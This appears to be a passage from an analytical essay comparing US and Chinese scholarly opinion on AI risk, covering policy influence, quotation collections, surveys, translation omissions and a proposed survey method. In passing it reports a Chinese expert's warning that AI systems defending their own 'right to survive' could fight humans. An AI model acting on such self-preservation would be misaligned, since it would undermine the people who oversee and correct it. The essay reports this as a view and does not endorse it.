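Governments in both countries have mostly ignored scholars who wanted to slow AI development. Russell, Bengio and Huang Tiejun signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but no leading company paused. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, but neither government has proposed one. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, but no such agreement existed in early December.

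Hinton may be another example. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari have taken up the cause, so Hinton has access to lawmakers. But Trump opposes a slowdown, and a bill would need either his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Zheng's case shows that prestige does not guarantee influence. In July 2025, three months after he lectured the Politburo, he warned in Shanghai that rushing AI into use would probably weaken human oversight. A month later the State Council published its "AI+" plan, which aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan must have been nearly finished when he spoke in Shanghai, too late to affect it. His April lecture came early enough, but if he gave the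 leaders the same warning then, it didn't stop them from setting those targets.

Chinese legal scholars have had a similar experience. The Academy of Social Sciences group proposed a national AI office in 2023, but China still has no single AI regulator. Individual provisions may be adopted more easily than whole statutes. Sacks mentions a proposal by government-linked academics to make AI providers prove that they weren't responsible for harm. In September 2026, China's highest court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage, but a court can reach that result from ordinary product law, without the academics' proposal.

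Scholars also give governments conflicting advice, which leaves officials free to choose. Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 article on the dangers of AGI and has lectured to the Politburo, now sits on China's national strategic advisory committee for AI. In December 2026, according to the Russian news site SIA, he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is the main thing" and opposed restrictions that would hold AI back. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, an exception that could be broad depending on who decides which systems qualify.

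## How well each community knows the other

Most Americans know Chinese thinking about AGI from a small number of translated statements. For example, someone who read only Gao Wen's 2021 warning about AGI, or only his 2026 remarks in favour of development, would misjudge him. Chinese readers see far more American writing, but often in versions that leave out the passages about China.

The views that foreigners know can be unrepresentative for three reasons. Somebody chose whom to quote or translate, speakers may say one thing to foreigners and another at home, and there are things people can't safely say or get funded. Collecting more quotations in the same way doesn't help.

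### Collections of quotations

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by experts and officials in the two countries. For China, they first searched for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, then added terms such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and the senior academics who advise them, and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They say they weren't trying to describe the debate over how likely such risks are.

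Quoting individual experts can show that a view exists but not how common it is. If 1 percent of 500 senior Chinese scholars feared extinction from AI, a thorough search would find five, one more than the four Chinese experts Wasil and Durgin quote by name. If 60 percent feared it, the search would find 300, but a short paper would still quote only a handful, so the two papers could look identical. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would need to know how many comparable scholars had disagreed or said nothing.

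In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank in Washington, told a congressional hearing he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about AI's risks, a remark that Logogram quotes. A few genuine Chinese warnings are enough to refute this, and Wasil and Durgin found several. For example, Fang Binxing wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could fight human beings.

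The paper's comparison between the countries is weaker. Its Chinese experts are mostly professors, while its American quotations come largely from members of Congress and witnesses who testified to them, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal. The paper therefore can't show whether Chinese scholars worry more or less than American ones.

MIRI's 2026 collection of promising signals has 12 entries and no stated method for choosing them. Nearly all come from events with foreigners in the audience, such as the UN Security Council, Davos and a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng Yi appears in four of them. The collection is good evidence of what Beijing is willing to tell foreigners, which a negotiator can use, but not of what Chinese scientists generally think. MIRI also dates China's AI safety association to June 2025, though it launched in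 February. June is when Carnegie published the English-language study that MIRI cites.

Discouraging examples are just as easy to find. China Media Project points out that Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet its model answered a question about exchange programmes for Uyghurs with a stock statement about the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures. That answer shows how the company follows Chinese content rules, but not whether its engineers worry about losing control of AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes Chinese pride in a video generator that alarmed Hollywood, but most of its evidence concerns the public and the film industry rather than scholars.

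### What surveys add

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. The students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction.

Americans had done the same in a similar poll that Corvino and Li cite, so the ranking doesn't show a national difference. The answers also depended on the question. When the students were asked which of AI's own risks concerned them most, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. The respondents were also elite students rather than scholars. They gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, so some may have chosen safe answers, particularly on whether the government should regulate AI (85 percent said yes).

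*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey emailed to 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, which received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 11 percent who named malicious use.

Respondents who feared both dangers had to choose one, so more than 3 percent may take existential risk seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for treating researchers as forecasters by asking them to put a probability on extinction. The criticism is reasonable, but asking for a single top worry tends to hide dangers that people consider serious but unlikely.

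The sample is also a poor basis for comparing countries. Of the respondents who named a country, 25 percent (roughly 940 people) worked in the United States and 8 percent (roughly 300) in China. The questionnaire was in English and went to researchers who had published in English, so scholars who publish only in Chinese were excluded. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 percent, but this matches the number of people who started the survey, and only 4.3 percent of those invited gave usable responses.

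### Who reads whom

The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Ding describing an "asymmetrical understanding" between the two communities. Most Chinese researchers could read English, and translators quickly put major Western work into Chinese, but little Chinese work was translated into English. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) found the same imbalance in writing about governance. When someone like Stuart Russell gives an interview, several Chinese outlets translate and analyse it.

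The imbalance remained in July 2026, when the podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he says that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read the American safety debate and report on it every day. He also attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua and could find no English-language coverage of it. His conversations were off the record, so outsiders can't check the story about the agent. Language is a weaker excuse for not reading Chinese work than it was in 2019, since AI can now translate an article in minutes, but readers still have to be interested in it.

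A few translators therefore strongly influence what Americans know. Ding sometimes lets ChinAI's readers vote on what he translates next, so the newsletter partly reflects what they already find interesting. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* announced a website of translated expert writing on AI risk. The site is a valuable source, but Concordia has little reason to include experts who see no risk. Wasil and Durgin name four Chinese experts and took all of their statements from the site, and MIRI used it for Zeng. When these two collections agree, it is partly because both draw on Concordia's selection.

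The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates Chinese documents and pairs them with expert commentary. In 2024, Arcesati and Creemers discussed four of its translations: a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a vice minister's remarks, a report of a State Council meeting, and an article by Huang Rihan, a journalism professor, and Yao Haolong, a master's student. Only the article was by academics. It is well known in English largely because CSIS translated it, so its prominence doesn't show that Huang and Yao are leading authorities in China.

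Even a careful translator makes mistakes that few English readers could catch. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding corrects his earlier conclusion that CAICT's safety tests had narrowed mostly to hallucination. He had missed its detailed tests of coding models.

Bit Wise's translation of a panel held in Beijing in March 2024 is unusually useful because it records what Chinese experts told a Chinese audience about AI risk. The speakers were Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Li Hang of ByteDance, all of whom had attended the international scientists' meeting in Beijing that month. Zhang told this audience too that AI might lead to human extinction, so the warning was not just for foreigners. But he suggested spending 10 or 15 percent of AI research money on safety, much less than the one-third that the scientists' 2023 statement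 had asked of leading developers.

The panel also shows disagreements that a joint statement leaves out. Zhang expected large general models to wipe out many specialised products, while Li thought small models would remain competitive for particular uses. Xue, a State Council adviser, doubted that China could pool its computing power nationally, even though a government agency was working on it. Such advisers can evidently express some doubt about current policy.

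Logogram argues that Chinese experts have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a view, but that a prominent person may sometimes repeat an assigned message. It argues that recent, superficial comments on AI safety are more suspect than long engagement with the subject. By that standard, Huang Tiejun's warnings deserve more weight than those of someone who took up the subject recently. Silence is harder to interpret because it may result from censorship. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as an engine of growth.

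### What changes in translation

For Chinese readers, the problem is instead that some of the American writing that reaches them is incomplete. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four Western works: "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy", "AI 2027" and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". The researcher found that 85 percent of the sources took no position on the work they discussed, which isn't the same as sympathy, yet called the overall pattern serious and sympathetic. The study may also have missed people who thought an essay worthless, since they may not have written about it.

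Competition between the United States and China is central to all four works, yet only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The figure was 18 percent for Amodei's essay. A large financial news service translated nearly all of his essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

These changes make Amodei look friendlier to China than he is. A commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* argues that Amodei's basic concern is highly capable AI, not any particular country. The commentator also noticed that Anthropic had joined the American campaign against Chinese technology, which someone who had read only the trimmed essay might have missed.

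The cuts probably come mostly from writers and editors, since all four originals are freely available in China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of nine items from April 2025, found franker discussion on less regulated platforms. One blogger referred to China as "East Big", and another called the scenario science fiction and then covered stolen models and Taiwan. An article on two mainstream sites, by contrast, published a timeline with every reference to China removed. Several writers gave the report's length as 76 pages when it has 71, so they were probably copying one another. A count of Chinese articles therefore overstates how many people read the original.

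Fudan's Chinese version of the RAND report by Predd and colleagues is a more scholarly case. The editors say they stayed faithful to the report's logic while making "necessary editorial refinements", but their English notice doesn't list these changes. They emphasise the report's case for limited cooperation and present it as a step towards "a shared future for humanity", which echoes a Chinese diplomatic slogan. None of this shows that they changed RAND's argument, but a Chinese scholar who wants to quote the report should still check the English original.

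Chinese editors also select American authors whose views are unusual. All four works in the AI Frontiers study predict superintelligence within a few years. But O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, most of whom thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

### What Americans have reason to write

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Companies have reasons to promote this story. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He also told them that OpenAI needed billions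 in public money, and one official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic may be right, but it would also benefit if Washington held back its Chinese competitors. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complains that the company has been hiring geopolitical analysts to brief officials, which the newspaper considers outside the company's proper role. As a Chinese state newspaper, it has its own interest in discrediting that advice.

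One donor, Open Philanthropy, has paid for work on both sides of the argument. It funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer names among the groups that shaped Washington's thinking about the race, and Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its own main funder. Audiences in Washington may matter more than donors. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret there that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. A finding that Beijing cares little about AGI is less useful to anyone seeking a budget.

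Security clearances create another bias. Americans who hold a clearance have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, and may need approval before they publish. An analyst who hopes for a government job has reason to avoid long stays in China, though these are among the best ways to learn about the country. Analysts who have seen classified intelligence can't cite it, so readers can't tell whether a confident claim is based on evidence or habit.

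These pressures on scholars in the United States are milder than those on scholars in China. Ding titled an issue of his newsletter *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, and Sacks and Matt Sheehan openly criticise the story of a US-China AI race. Such criticism may lose them some influence in Washington, but a Chinese scholar who attacked a settled Party position would risk much more.

### A fairer study

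To measure opinion fairly, researchers would have to choose scholars without knowing their views. They could list recent authors on AI from English-language databases and from CNKI, the main database of Chinese journals. They would then group these scholars by country, field and seniority and sample at random within each group, to avoid comparing Chinese engineers with American lawyers. About 400 responses per field in each country would give a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points, if the people who answered resembled those who didn't. To check that, the researchers could phone a random sample of non-responders and offer them higher payments.

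The questions should describe things instead of naming them, using "a system that does nearly all mental work as well as a skilled adult" rather than "AGI" or *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and "people can no longer switch it off" rather than "loss of control". Respondents should say how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and which worries them most.

To study how audience affects what people say, the researchers could pair statements the same person made at home and abroad within a few months of each other. Coders from both countries would rate the statements without seeing the names. Zhang Hongjiang's panel remarks and the statement from that month's international meeting would make a good first pair.

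Constraint needs a more indirect method, such as a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "my government is pushing AI too fast" or "my institution exaggerates the foreign threat". Nobody reveals an answer to the sensitive item, but the researchers can estimate how many people agree with it:

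share who agree = average count with five statements − average count with four

If the averages are 2.2 and 1.9, about 30 percent agree. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With 2,000 in each half it would still be about 6, so the method is worth using for only one or two questions.

Running the survey in China would be the hardest part. Foreign organisations need a licensed Chinese partner and official approval, and officials could remove the most sensitive questions. The researchers should agree in advance to publish any questions they have to drop and to leave them out of the comparison, even if American respondents have already answered them.
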